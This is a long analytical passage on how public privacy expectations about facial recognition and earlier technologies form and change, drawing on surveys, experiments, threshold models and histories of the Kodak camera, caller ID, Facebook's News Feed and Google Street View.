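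Facebook used both opt-out and opt-in defaults for face recognition. Tag Suggestions was on unless a user turned it off. Facebook said the master switch it announced in 2017 would be off by default or would follow the user's earlier choice, according to McInnis (2019), *Request to Investigate Facebook, Inc.'s Misrepresentations of its Face Recognition Setting*, a complaint by the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. But when Consumer Reports had 31 American users check their accounts in May 2019, eight still had the old control instead of the new switch, and the old control was on by default for new accounts. Face recognition became opt-in later that year, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is ending face recognition, will delete all user data*, and the Illinois settlement then required Facebook to turn it off for everyone who had not opted in.

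By November 2021 an active setting should therefore have meant that the user had agreed to it. If 84 percent of users had ignored the setting, no more than 16 percent could have had it on. Facebook must either have persuaded many more people to answer, presumably with prompts, or have counted some settings from before the change. Pesenti did not say how many users had seen a request, how it was worded or how many had refused. The figure shows that many people were willing to have the feature, or at least to click past a question about it. The other two-thirds include people who never answered as well as people who said no, so they can't all be counted as opponents.

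### Declining the airport camera

Few travellers decline face checks at American airports. Biometric Update's *Civil rights groups say CBP ignored them and skipped public feedback* reports the argument that the low refusal rate at border checks reflects a lack of awareness rather than acceptance.

The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group founded by Joy Buolamwini, collected 420 reports from travellers at 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. Ninety-nine percent of the travellers said no officer had told them they could refuse facial recognition, and half did not report seeing a sign, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*. Of those who refused, 67 percent reported hostile treatment or what they took to be extra scrutiny. Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program,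 report finds* (2025) adds that 74 percent had not known they could opt out.

These travellers volunteered through an Algorithmic Justice League campaign that also publicised the right to refuse, according to the group's *Comply to Fly?*. People with a bad experience had more reason to take part, which probably inflates the figure for hostile treatment. The sample probably also overstates awareness, since people who follow such a campaign should know their rights better than most.

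A refusal rate means little unless it counts only people who knew they could refuse. If 1 percent of travellers declined and 74 percent did not know they could, the rate among those who knew would be nearly 4 percent. That would still be low, and many travellers may approve of the technology. In a 2024 survey by Ipsos and the U.S. Travel Association, an industry group, 78 percent supported the TSA's use of biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Airport biometrics one thing most Americans agree on*. But some may comply only to avoid an argument just before a flight.

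### Resignation and how to measure it

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. Marketing companies often argue instead that people who hand over data have accepted a fair exchange. Facebook's 2009 redesign would fit Draper and Turow's account, since someone whose choices a company has overridden has good reason to doubt its next set of controls.

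Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, tried to measure how common resignation is. They surveyed 2,014 American adults in August and September 2022, with an unrestricted grant from Facebook. They counted people as resigned if they agreed with two statements scattered among ten others: that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online (91 percent agreed), and that they had come to believe they had little such control (79 percent). Seventy-four percent agreed with both. The figure was 58 percent in a 2015 survey, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*.

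This measure of resignation is generous. Because 91 percent agreed with one statement and 79 percent with the other, at least 70 percent had to agree with both, and about 72 percent would have if the two answers were unrelated. The measure also counts people who feel they have little control but keep trying to get more. If only people who see no point in resisting count as resigned, a better upper limit is the 46 percent who agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data.

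The survey's evidence that resignation explains behaviour is also weaker than it looks. When Turow and colleagues described a supermarket offering discounts in return for personal information, 47 percent of respondents said they would accept, and 81 percent of these were resigned. But so were most people who did not accept:

(0.74 − 0.47 × 0.81) / 0.53 ≈ 0.68, or 68 percent

Resigned people were somewhat more likely to take the offer, but resignation was too common to clearly separate those who took it from those who didn't. Half of those who took it also agreed with the idea of trading data for benefits, so a person can be resigned and still approve of the trade.

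Many people who were resigned also knew little about data practices. Turow and colleagues gave respondents 17 true-or-false statements on the subject, and 77 percent got nine or fewer right. Fifty-seven percent of the sample scored this low and were resigned, while only 5 percent scored higher and were not resigned. Only 44 percent knew that Facebook's settings let them limit what it shared with advertisers. Yet teaching people more might not make them less resigned, because 84 percent of those with education beyond a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70 percent of those who had not gone past high school.

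### Telling approval, ignorance and resignation apart

Someone who leaves face recognition on may approve of it, may not know about the setting, or may think changing it is pointless. These three groups would probably react differently if they learned more or if the default changed.

| Reason for inaction | After a plain notice with an easy off switch | After the company turns the feature off for everyone | Answer to "Should this be allowed?" |
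|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Few turn it off | Many turn it back on | Yes |
| Ignorance | Many turn it off | Few turn it back on | Often no, after learning what it does |
| Resignation | Few turn it off unless they trust the switch | Few turn it back on | No |

None of these tests is enough alone. People who approve of a feature may not bother to turn it back on, and someone who has only just heard of the practice could still answer the last question approvingly. The best evidence would come from asking people what they think ought to happen, then randomly choosing some of them to receive the notice or the new default.

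One real product, a plug-in called Facebook Privacy Watcher, came close to testing the effect of a clear notice. It made it easier to see who could view each part of a profile, and more than 44,000 people downloaded it. According to *Private Date Exposure in Facebook and the Impact of Comprehensible Audience Selection* (2015), the total amount of visible content did not fall dramatically, but users hid sensitive items such as friend lists and family members. They had apparently been content to share much of their profile but unaware of how exposed some parts were. Because they had sought out a privacy tool, they were probably more concerned and less resigned than the average user, so the result may not apply to people who never looked for one.

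Apple's rules for apps make it possible to test the effect of the default. Turow and colleagues note that an app must get a user to click a button agreeing before it can track their activity across other apps. Refusing takes no more effort than agreeing, so a person who was resigned to tracking can now stop it with one tap. Facebook's face recognition had no such uniform prompt for most of the time it existed. Facebook did switch from one default to the other, so it could compare what the same users did before and after, but in 2021 it published only the share of users who had the feature on.

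## Experiments and models of what changes privacy expectations

Surveys and usage records can show that people's views or settings changed, but they are much worse at showing why, because a court ruling, a scandal and a new phone may all come between two polls. To separate such causes, researchers have timed surveys around a single event, given randomly chosen people different information, or observed volunteers in artificial situations. These methods identify causes better, but they usually cover much shorter periods and small or unusual groups.

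Several of these studies come from American law, where "expectation" has its own meaning. Under a test from the 1967 case *Katz v. United States*, the police conduct a search, and so usually need a warrant, when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable. This makes public opinion part of the law, and lawyers have long worried that the law also shapes public opinion.

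### The ruling on phone searches

In 1979 the US Supreme Court imagined a government announcing on national television that the police would enter homes without warrants. Nobody could then expect privacy at home, so the *Katz* test, taken literally, would no longer protect people there. Facial recognition could lead to the same loss of protection if people came to expect whatever the police did and judges then ruled that those people had lost nothing.

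Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether court rulings change people's expectations of privacy. They chose *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on 25 June 2014 that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The ruling was clear, unanimous, surprising and widely reported, so it was more likely than most to change what people expected.

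Respondents imagined a man under arrest and things the police might do, such as reading his text messages or opening his backpack. For each, they said whether he would reasonably expect the police to do it and whether the Constitution allowed it without a warrant. The table gives the average answers about his phone, and a higher score means people expected more privacy.

| Interview dates | Adults | Expected privacy (1 to 5) | Phone searches thought to need a warrant |
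|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 June 2014 | 700 | 2.79 | 66% |
| 1–2 July 2014 | 751 | 3.00 | 72% |
| 26 May–2 June 2015 | 1,399 | 2.74 | 66% |
| 21 July–4 August 2016 | 1,294 | 2.78 | 65% |

Expectations of privacy rose in the week after the ruling, but the increase had disappeared by the following year. The effect was tiny even while it lasted, with differences between the four waves accounting for about 0.4 percent of the variation in expected privacy and 0.3 percent of the variation in answers about warrants. Views of physical searches, which the ruling did not cover, did not change significantly.

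Only people who had heard of the ruling seem to have responded to it. In July 2014, 40 percent of respondents said they had heard of it, and their average score was 3.19, compared with 2.88 for everyone else. A year later, only 21 percent said they had heard of it, and they no longer expected more privacy than the others.

Kugler and Strahilevitz recruited participants separately for each wave through one commercial panel, so the study is a repeated cross-section and can't show whether particular people learned of the ruling and then forgot it.

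The two main questions were also about what the police were likely to do and what the law allowed, not what the police ought to be allowed to do. Someone could have believed throughout that the police should leave phones alone, but learned and soon forgotten that the Supreme Court agreed. The result is therefore strong evidence that the public learned little from a famous ruling, but weaker evidence that the ruling left their values unchanged.

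### Telling people about a ruling

At the end of each survey after the ruling, Kugler and Strahilevitz told everyone what the court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who had not heard of the ruling, the average score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, four times the increase that followed the ruling itself. The share of phone searches they thought required a warrant rose from 67 to 84 percent.

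Kugler and Strahilevitz anticipated this and warned that people tend to repeat what they have just been told in a survey. An experiment in which people receive information and answer questions minutes later can therefore show a large effect, even if the same information has almost no lasting effect when people get it from the news.

They also asked about a ruling issued five days after *Riley*, in which the justices decided by five votes to four that a company owned by religious objectors could exclude contraception from its employees' health insurance. Far more people had heard of this case, 65 percent, yet average opinion did not change significantly. Liberals and conservatives moved further apart in the following days, but the gap returned to its earlier size within a year. A divided ruling on facial recognition might likewise polarise people for a while without changing average opinion.

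One comparison question, about facial recognition, was whether the police would violate people's reasonable expectations of privacy by checking fans entering the Super Bowl stadium against images of known terrorists. On a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", the average answer was 2.67 before the ruling, 2.69 just after it, 2.56 a year later and 2.47 in 2016. *Riley* is unlikely to have caused the fall, since it strengthened privacy and the average did not drop immediately afterwards. Americans may have become slightly more tolerant of scanning crowds for terrorists in those two years, for reasons the study did not test.

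Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that a ruling that took privacy away might affect people differently. They also accept that effects could emerge after five, ten or twenty years, if people notice the police behaving differently and come to see it as normal. They doubt this happens often, because most people never see most kinds of police search. They add that a prediction of an effect only after a decade or two may be impossible to disprove, since so much else will have changed by then.

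### Court rulings after thirty years

In *Katz's Imperfect Circle*, Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) repeated part of a 1993 study to look for such long-term effects. They found little evidence that precedent or government action shapes people's beliefs about privacy, with one exception. An early presentation of the work (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2024) gives figures for 118 American adults recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Participants rated how intrusive police methods were, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely).

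| Police method | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the outside of a car in public | 20 | 36 |
| Questioning someone on a pavement for ten minutes | 70 | 46 |
| Going through rubbish in opaque bags | 45 | 58 |
| Using smart glasses to identify someone by face | Not asked | 61 |
| Obtaining someone's voiceprint | 48 | 71 |
| Reading bank records | 72 | 86 |
| Reading a personal diary | 86 | 91 |

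In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the police did not need a warrant to search rubbish left outside a home, but people rated the practice 13 points more intrusive in 2023 than in 1993. If people adjusted their views to the law, the rating should have fallen. The 1993 and 2023 ratings of the fifteen methods in both studies had a correlation of 0.77, so people still ranked them in much the same order. The 2023 ratings did not correlate significantly with the court's view of which methods invade privacy.

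Questioning someone on the pavement was the only method whose rating fell significantly. Jacobi and Jaeger suggest that people may have absorbed a famous ruling that allows brief stops or become used to the stops themselves, but their data can't separate the two explanations. Either would fit Kugler and Strahilevitz's point about visibility, since passers-by can see police stop someone in the street but can't see them read bank records.

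Identifying someone with smart glasses received the lowest rating of the five new technologies in the survey. Its score was close to that for stopping drivers at a roadblock (60) and well below that for flying a camera drone over someone's back garden (81). Individual ratings of the glasses varied widely. The question was about police use, so the result is a poor guide to what people would think of a stranger wearing the glasses.

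The five new methods together seemed more intrusive than the fifteen older ones, which Jacobi and Jaeger interpret as a reaction to new technology. But the new list included hiding a listening device on someone's desk, and the old list included looking at a parked car. To isolate the effect of novelty, a study would have to describe the same intrusion carried out with an old tool and with a new one.

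Two small samples thirty years apart are also weak evidence of a trend, because any rises and falls in between would have gone unrecorded. Participants in 2023 gave higher ratings to twelve of the fifteen older methods, which could mean that concern had grown or that these online workers used the scale differently.

### The opinion of the majority

The same 118 people then took part in an experiment on the influence of other people's opinions. They read eight scenarios in which the police obtained information stored by a new technology. Each scenario came with supposed research evidence about the share of society that believed people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in that information. The share was 23, 51, 74 or 89 percent, and some participants saw words such as "a supermajority" instead of a number. Participants then rated their own view on a scale from 0 (clearly no expectation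 of privacy) to 100 (a clear expectation of privacy).

People reported a stronger expectation of privacy after reading that a majority expected it. Whether the majority was 51 or 89 percent made no detectable difference, nor did whether it was described in words or numbers. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference between 51 and 89 percent, but the increase between 23 and 51 percent was clear.

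Other people's opinions therefore seem to have much more influence than the courts. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because the legal phrase refers to what society accepts as reasonable. A participant who took the phrase literally would treat the majority's view as evidence of the right answer. She could change her answer about what society expects without changing her mind about what the police should do.

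Jacobi and Jaeger's participants also answered straight after reading the figures, and nobody asked them again a month later to see whether their answers had changed. Kugler and Strahilevitz's respondents likewise answered straight after reading when their score rose from 2.83 to 3.67. In ordinary life, people also hear conflicting claims about what the majority thinks, often from organisations that want to persuade them.

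Even so, the finding is some reason to care about how pollsters present their results. If readers take their idea of what is reasonable from headline figures, such as the 97 percent acceptance the Home Office reported for searches using recorded images, a generous way of counting could make a practice more acceptable. This would have to happen repeatedly, over years, to change a norm, and the experiment can't show whether the effect would accumulate or wear off.

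### A year with cameras at home

People who predict that the public will get used to facial recognition usually mean habituation, the weakening of a reaction through repeated exposure. Testing this requires months of exposure rather than a few minutes with a questionnaire. For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues (2012) put video cameras with microphones in ten Finnish homes and logged the occupants' use of computers, smartphones, televisions and store loyalty cards.

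Twelve people took part in the twelve-month study. They answered a questionnaire every month and gave interviews after six and twelve months. According to CNN, most were in their twenties and half were students.

*Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), a university release, reports that the surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in all but one of the twelve participants. The computer logging disturbed them as much as the cameras did. One household left after six months because the loss of privacy had become unbearable. For the others, the negative reactions levelled off after about three months, and ten of the twelve participants said they had got used to the lack of privacy.

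Nearly everyone had also changed what they did in front of the sensors, so those ten are weaker evidence of habituation than they seem. Some gave up favourite activities or moved them out of the house. Others went to internet cafés so the researchers could not log their browsing. Oulasvirta and colleagues attribute the levelling off to these adjustments. The participants may have been less upset partly because the cameras were recording less of what they wanted to hide.

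People who have become habituated should stay calm if a camera catches something private, whereas people who have been avoiding the camera should become upset again. Oulasvirta found that an unexpected social event could disrupt participants' new routines and make them question the arrangement. This suggests that much of the original discomfort remained.

Avoidance may also explain why adaptation at home is a poor guide to adaptation in public. Participants could undress in a room without a camera, but pedestrians can do little to keep their faces off street cameras. They might get used to these cameras faster, because the cameras record less intimate things, or more slowly, because they have so little control over them. Or they may be resigned to them, a reaction that *From Neglect to Resignation* (2026), a paper on mobile privacy, reviews alongside adaptation and fatigue.

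Participants also cared who was watching, and were most afraid that the authorities, their friends or their employers would see private footage. Oulasvirta told CNN that the researchers could reduce the perceived threat simply by explaining who was watching and why. Someone may therefore become comfortable with a camera whose footage goes to a research team without accepting one whose footage goes to the police, because the police are, in Nissenbaum's terms, a different recipient.

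A later study by Anne-Sophie Cases and co-authors followed people in an experimental apartment full of connected devices. The devices could give residents a general feeling of well-being but repeatedly caused them stress. Oulasvirta's participants had reported no benefits from being watched, but the products people live with usually offer some benefit. People may therefore accept a device because it is useful while still disliking its sensors.

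The Finnish volunteers had responded to an internet advertisement, and people who strongly objected to cameras at home were unlikely to apply. This probably made adaptation look easier than it would be for most people, although Oulasvirta pointed out that nobody volunteers for the surveillance that comes with a new television. The participants also knew that the experiment would end. A one-year study of twelve adults cannot reproduce what would happen over several decades, as children grew up with the cameras and had no time without them to compare.

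### Personal taste and shared rules about photos

Unlike habituation, a norm requires people to share a rule. In *Privacy Norms and Preferences for Photos Posted Online*, Hoyle, Stark and colleagues tried to separate shared rules from personal taste by showing 279 Mechanical Turk workers photographs of home interiors. The photographs varied in room type, number of people and whether a computer or phone screen was visible.

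Participants said whether they agreed that each picture was private and should not be on social media. They answered as if they had seen it online, as if they had taken it, and as if it showed them or their own home. The table gives the share of judgements in which they considered the photo private.

| Who is in the photo | Saw it online | Took it | In it, or own home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13% | 13% | 21% |
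| One man | 24% | 26% | 33% |
| One woman | 35% | 37% | 45% |
| Two women | 14% | 14% | 18% |
| A man and a woman | 9% | 11% | 10% |

In Hoyle and colleagues' study, how private a photo seemed depended most on whether somebody appeared alone in it. The room made no significant difference, and photos with a screen seemed slightly less private, perhaps because these screens showed nothing readable. The researchers had expected people to be more protective of bedrooms and screens.

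Hoyle and colleagues then measured participants' own preferences, using three established privacy questionnaires and their own question about whether someone was generally private or open. People who called themselves private had roughly three times the odds of wanting a given photo kept offline. But accounting for these preferences hardly changed the effect of what the photo showed. Private and open people disagreed about how many photos to keep offline, but they seem to have used similar cues to decide which ones. Hoyle and colleagues regard this shared pattern as the norm.

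The oldest and best known of the established scales measures whether people think consumers have lost control of their information and whether companies and laws protect it. It did not predict judgements about the photos at all. Surveys of general privacy concern may therefore be a poor guide to what people think of a friend posting their picture.

Calling this pattern a "norm" overstates it, however. Participants said what they themselves thought should not be online, which is closer to a personal attitude than to a belief about what others approve of. Hoyle and colleagues did not ask whether they would disapprove of a friend who posted the picture. Participants agreed about which photos were more private, but they usually didn't object to posting them. Even for photos of a woman on her own, more than half of the judgements were that posting was not a problem.

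The results also suggest one way opinions can appear to change when norms have not. The same participants were stricter when they imagined being in the picture than when they imagined taking it. Someone who first tags her friends and later appears in their albums could start objecting without changing her view of what is right in either position.

After their main analysis, Hoyle and colleagues noticed that when participants imagined having taken a photo or being in it, they were less protective of it if its subjects looked at the camera. The researchers treat this as only suggestive. A plausible reason is that someone who looks at a camera knows it is there, while a person facing someone in smart glasses often doesn't.

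Because the study was done only once, it can't show whether people used the same cues before social networks existed. It also used only photos of adults who appeared to be white, and its workers were unusually well educated and used to technology. Repeating it with the same photos every few years would at least show whether the judgements were changing.

### How one person can change the outcome

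Threshold models can explain why a group abandons a shared rule abruptly. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 version, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Consider a club of 100 people who tag one another in photos without asking. One member will object whatever the others do, so her threshold is 0. Another will object once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to a member who will object only after the other 99. The number of objectors in each round follows from the number in the round before:

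objectors next round = number of members whose threshold is no higher than the number of objectors now

In the first round, only the member with threshold 0 objects. Her objection leads the member with threshold 1 to object, and their two objections lead the member with threshold 2 to object. After 100 rounds, the whole club objects to tagging without permission.

If one member's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first member still objects, but nobody will join after seeing only one objector, so the protest ends with her. A visitor would see one objector instead of the 100 in the original club, and would think her eccentric.

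| Change to the club | Average threshold | Final number of objectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.50 | 100 |
| One member's threshold rises from 1 to 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| One member's threshold rises from 50 to 51 | 49.51 | 50 |

An opinion poll could not distinguish these clubs, because 98 of the 100 members are identical in all three. So a small change in attitudes can have a large effect on behaviour, and people in two places can behave differently without feeling very differently.

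The model also shows how change can be slow at first and then sudden. Suppose twenty members each have a different threshold, from 0 to 19, and the other eighty all have a threshold of 20. If each round takes a month, the number of objectors grows by one a month for twenty months. In the twenty-first month, the remaining eighty object. A researcher who extrapolated from the first fifteen months would have predicted that the change would take another seven years.

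The same reasoning applies to acceptance. If people start tagging without asking once enough of their friends do, a norm against it can collapse just as quickly. The model explains the speed of a change but does not predict whether it will be towards permission or prohibition.

Applying the model to real events is much harder. The number of American cities and counties ending their contracts with Flock quadrupled in August 2026. Councils may have been following each other, as the model suggests, but The Washington Post had also just published its report on alleged stalking by officers. Councils reacting separately to the report could produce the same pattern as councils influencing each other. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know what each council would have done if the others had done nothing.

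Thresholds are also hard to measure in advance, since few people know how many objectors they would need to see before objecting themselves. A researcher who chooses the thresholds afterwards can make the model fit almost any history. The simple form of the model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else, that thresholds stay fixed and that nobody leaves, which becomes less realistic over time. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* argues that it is difficult to predict when a society will reach a tipping point because experimental data are lacking. It describes a large laboratory experiment in which preferences shift gradually and participants must decide when to abandon the old norm.

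### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues created small societies in which they could control the number of dissenters. They recruited 194 people online and divided them at random into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing, but every group soon settled on one name.

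Centola and colleagues then added people who worked for them and always typed a different name. In five groups, these dissenters made up less than 25 percent of the members and failed each time, with an average of only 6 percent of the other participants using the new name by the last round. In the other five groups, the dissenters made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the other participants adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra dissenter made the difference between failure and success.

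It may seem strange that a quarter of a group can overturn a convention, when anyone who switches early will usually fail to match the next partner. The explanation offered by Centola and colleagues is that people decide on the basis of a limited number of recent meetings. In their model, a participant remembers about the last twelve partners and picks the name that would have earned the most with them. If a share p of the group uses the new name, the chance that at least seven of twelve random partners used it is:

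P = Σ (from k = 7 to 12) C(12, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k partners out of twelve. When p is 15 percent, the chance is about 0.07 percent, so hardly anyone meets enough dissenters to switch. When p is 25 percent, it is about 1.4 percent, roughly twenty times as high. A few people then switch after happening to meet unusually many dissenters, which raises p for everyone else and makes the next switch more likely. In the full model, people with longer memories need a larger minority to persuade them, but still well under half of the group.

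An important strength of the experiment is that the researchers set the size of the minority themselves. When dissent grows in a real society, it is usually impossible to tell whether the dissenters caused the change or just noticed it early. But the experiment had only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25 percent to be a universal figure. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 percent.

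The participants also had no reason to care which name won, whereas people have feelings about privacy and some have a financial interest in its absence. Centola and colleagues added a bias towards the existing convention to their model, and a slightly larger minority could still overturn it. They did not test this on people with strong convictions, or on a group whose members could form separate circles and keep different rules. The dissenters in the experiment also never tired, compromised or moved on to another cause, as real campaigners may do over twenty years.

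Asking friends before posting their pictures is the privacy norm most like the experiment. Friends deal with each other repeatedly, notice what the others do and want to avoid quarrels. A few people who always asked, and complained when others didn't, might change the habits of a whole circle. Centola and colleagues mention that a small minority might change what people consider appropriate to share with strangers on social media.

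Their figure does not apply to opinion polls about companies. In Pew's 2019 survey, 54 percent of Americans objected to advertisers' use of facial recognition, more than twice the share that overturned a convention in the experiment. But those Americans had only answered a question, while Centola's dissenters acted on their position in every meeting. The experiment's participants could also end the old convention by typing another name, whereas shoppers can't switch off a camera in an advertising display, however many of them object to it.

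## How long earlier technologies took, and what the intervals imply

This section looks at earlier technologies because no experiment can follow a society for twenty years. Handheld cameras, caller ID, Facebook's News Feed and Google Street View also alarmed people when they appeared, and enough time has passed to see what happened next. For each, we can try to measure the time from launch to the first protest, to a change in the product, to a law and to stable public opinion.

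### Handheld cameras

Before 1888, photography needed expert knowledge and bulky equipment, and most people sat for a professional in a studio (Lake, 2019, *Kodak Camera*). That year George Eastman introduced the Kodak. Customers pressed a button to take a picture, then posted the camera to the factory, which developed the film. Anyone who could afford the camera could now photograph strangers.

Alarm about the Kodak began almost immediately. Sherman dates the newspaper warning "Beware the Kodak" to 1888. In the same year, the anti-obscenity campaigner Anthony Comstock arrested an amateur photographer for selling pictures that put women's heads on other women's naked bodies, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Rise of the Camera Launched a Fight*. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, argued in the Harvard Law Review for a legal right to privacy. They complained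 about snapshots and newspapers, but they also wrote that people had for years wanted a remedy for the unauthorised circulation of portraits, so part of the grievance was older than the Kodak.

Manners took longer to adapt. Lake quotes a Ladies' Home Journal article from 1900, twelve years after the Kodak's launch, which complained that the etiquette of the "kodaker" had not kept pace with the camera.

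The law changed because a milling company used Abigail Roberson's portrait to advertise flour. Roberson, a 17-year-old orphan from Rochester, New York, had the portrait taken for her own use and later saw it on a bag of flour in a neighbour's house (Gandhi, 2026, *A Teen Girl's Stolen Photo Sparked America's First Battle Over Image Rights*). The company had printed about 25,000 copies. She asked for $15,000 and an order for the company to stop.

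Roberson lost in the New York Court of Appeals in June 1902 (*Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co.*). Chief Judge Alton Parker wrote that nobody seemed to have asserted a right to privacy before about 1890. He feared that courts would have to extend such a right beyond pictures to written descriptions of people and even to neighbours' remarks about their looks. But he added that the legislature could forbid the use of someone's picture in advertising. It did so in 1903 after a public outcry, and Gandhi describes the act as the first state privacy law, still in force today.

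The first statute therefore came fifteen years after the Kodak, but it dealt with only one of the complaints. It required a company to get written consent before using someone's face to sell flour, but did not stop a stranger from photographing that person on the beach. When Parker ran for president, he protested that he should be able to put his hands in his pockets without fear of being "snapped by some fellow with a camera". Roberson wrote to remind him that he had no such right. Smithsonian magazine argues that she would still be correct today.

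Sherman cited the camera as a reason for restraint, pointing out that regulators had acted against harmful uses without requiring a consent form before anyone could appear in a photograph. But New York did require written consent for one use, and the Illinois biometric law is closer to that rule than to a licence for cameras.

Nobody polled Americans about snapshots in 1900, so no one can date when most of them stopped minding being photographed. Felix Salmon, writing about Google Glass in the Columbia Journalism Review, observes that the "kodak fiends" who once annoyed the wealthy residents of Newport could now photograph people outside a tennis tournament there without anyone objecting. The change therefore happened at some point within a period of more than a century.

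### Caller ID

Caller ID, which shows the number of an incoming call before anyone answers, drew objections before customers could buy it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Call Identification feature sparks invasion-of-privacy charges* reports that New Jersey's utility regulator held a public hearing in September 1987 on whether New Jersey Bell could test the service. The state's public advocate worried that callers' numbers would end up with "snoopy governmental agencies" or with hotlines that only claimed to be confidential. The ACLU expected people to stop reporting child abuse. A quarter of the company's residential customers paid to keep their numbers unpublished. In a survey of these customers, half had no problem with the service, but 40 percent opposed it.

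The state police superintendent supported the service because harassing calls were one of his force's biggest problems. Supporters were defending the privacy of the person called, while opponents were defending the caller's.

American states then regulated caller ID differently. By January 1990 California had banned the service unless callers could block the display of their numbers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Hope to Disconnect New Technology That Displays Caller's Phone Number*. Maryland's phone company launched caller ID without blocking in October 1989, and thirteen months later regulators ordered the company to provide blocking free. A Pennsylvania court ruled caller ID illegal in May 1990, while a South Carolina court approved it that November. Both states' supreme courts upheld these rulings, according to Lee (1993) in *U.S. Telecommunications Privacy Policy and Caller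 ID*. New Jersey, where the dispute began, did not get blocking until 1993.

Lee also cites a 1990 Harris poll in which 48 percent of Americans wanted blocking, 27 percent wanted to outlaw the service and 23 percent wanted no limits. So 71 percent would have allowed it in some form, but when Harris asked simply whether companies should offer it, 55 percent agreed. A historian who had only one of these two figures could describe the public of 1990 as comfortable with the service or as evenly split, depending on which figure it was.

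A national rule took several more years. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted one in March 1994 that overrode some of the states' rules, but its main sections did not take effect until 1 December 1995 (FCC, 1995). California's carriers had until June 1996, according to the California Public Utilities Commission. The state had wanted automatic blocking for unlisted numbers, but the US Supreme Court declined to reinstate that plan in May 1996, as the Los Angeles Times' *Unlisted Lines Won't Get Automatic Caller ID Block* reports. Under the federal standard, callers who had not chosen to block every call had to dial a code before each call on which they wanted to hide their number.

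Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Caller ID* criticises that standard as the weaker protection. It reports that 74 percent of Californians polled knew about caller ID, and that about half of households were expected to choose complete blocking. By 2001 about a quarter of Californians subscribed to caller ID, according to the encyclopedia entry *Telephone Caller Identification (Caller ID)*.

Tedium (2019) notes that people first saw caller ID as a risk to the person dialling but now value it as protection from automated sales calls. The norm that formed favours the person called, but it formed after regulators had given callers a code to hide their numbers. It is therefore hard to say how much the worry faded because people got used to caller ID and how much because callers could block it.

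### News Feed

Facebook introduced News Feed on 5 September 2006. It collected updates that users could already see on their friends' profiles and put them on one page. Hundreds of thousands of users protested within days. On 8 September Mark Zuckerberg apologised and Facebook added controls that let users keep some kinds of update out of the feed.

This was a very fast response, partly because one company could change the product overnight and partly because everyone who logged in saw the problem. Users also organised the protest on Facebook itself, where the feed showed it to their friends. But Facebook kept the feed, and the protest faded.

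Users may have come to approve of Facebook broadcasting their updates, or merely become resigned to it. Nobody seems to have surveyed the same people in 2006 and again later about whether Facebook should do this.

### Street View in Germany

Google's camera cars began photographing German streets in 2008, and residents and local officials objected before any of the pictures appeared. In 2009 Google agreed with Hamburg's data protection authority to let people have their homes blurred before publication. About 244,000 households had asked for this by the time Street View opened in twenty German cities in November 2010.

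That was roughly 3 percent of the households in those cities. As with Facebook's settings, the other 97 percent did not necessarily approve. Even so, 3 percent was enough to leave blurred buildings on many streets, and in April 2011 Google said it would not extend the service. The German pictures grew steadily older until July 2023, when Google published new ones:

November 2010 to July 2023 = 12 years 8 months

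People who had objected in 2010 had to object again if they wanted their homes blurred in the new pictures. There was much less protest this time. Germans had spent those years looking at street pictures of other countries and carrying phones with cameras, so they may have become used to such pictures. They may also have noticed that the burglaries some critics predicted had not happened in other countries, which would have given them a reason to change their minds.

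### The intervals side by side

The table measures each interval from the launch or first trial, so an event that came earlier has no positive length.

| Technology and starting date | To protest | To a change in the product | To law | To stable opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld cameras, 1888 | Less than a year | None found | 15 years (New York, advertising only) | Unknown, no early surveys |
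| Caller ID, 1987 | Before the trial | About 3 years (blocking in Maryland) | Just over 2 years (California), about 8 years (national rule) | Unknown, no repeated survey |
| News Feed, September 2006 | Within a day | 3 days | No specific law | Unknown, no repeated survey |
| Street View in Germany, November 2010 | About 2 years before launch | Before launch (blurring), 5 months (expansion stopped) | No specific law | Unknown, little protest by 2023 |
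| Facebook's Tag Suggestions, December 2010 | 1 day (first objections), 6 months (outcry) | 19 months or less (new controls), almost 11 years (shutdown) | Illinois law 2 years before launch | Unknown, no survey before launch |

The longest interval for face tagging works out as follows:

15 December 2010 to 15 December 2020 = 10 years

15 December 2020 to 2 November 2021 = 10 months 18 days

total ≈ 10.9 years

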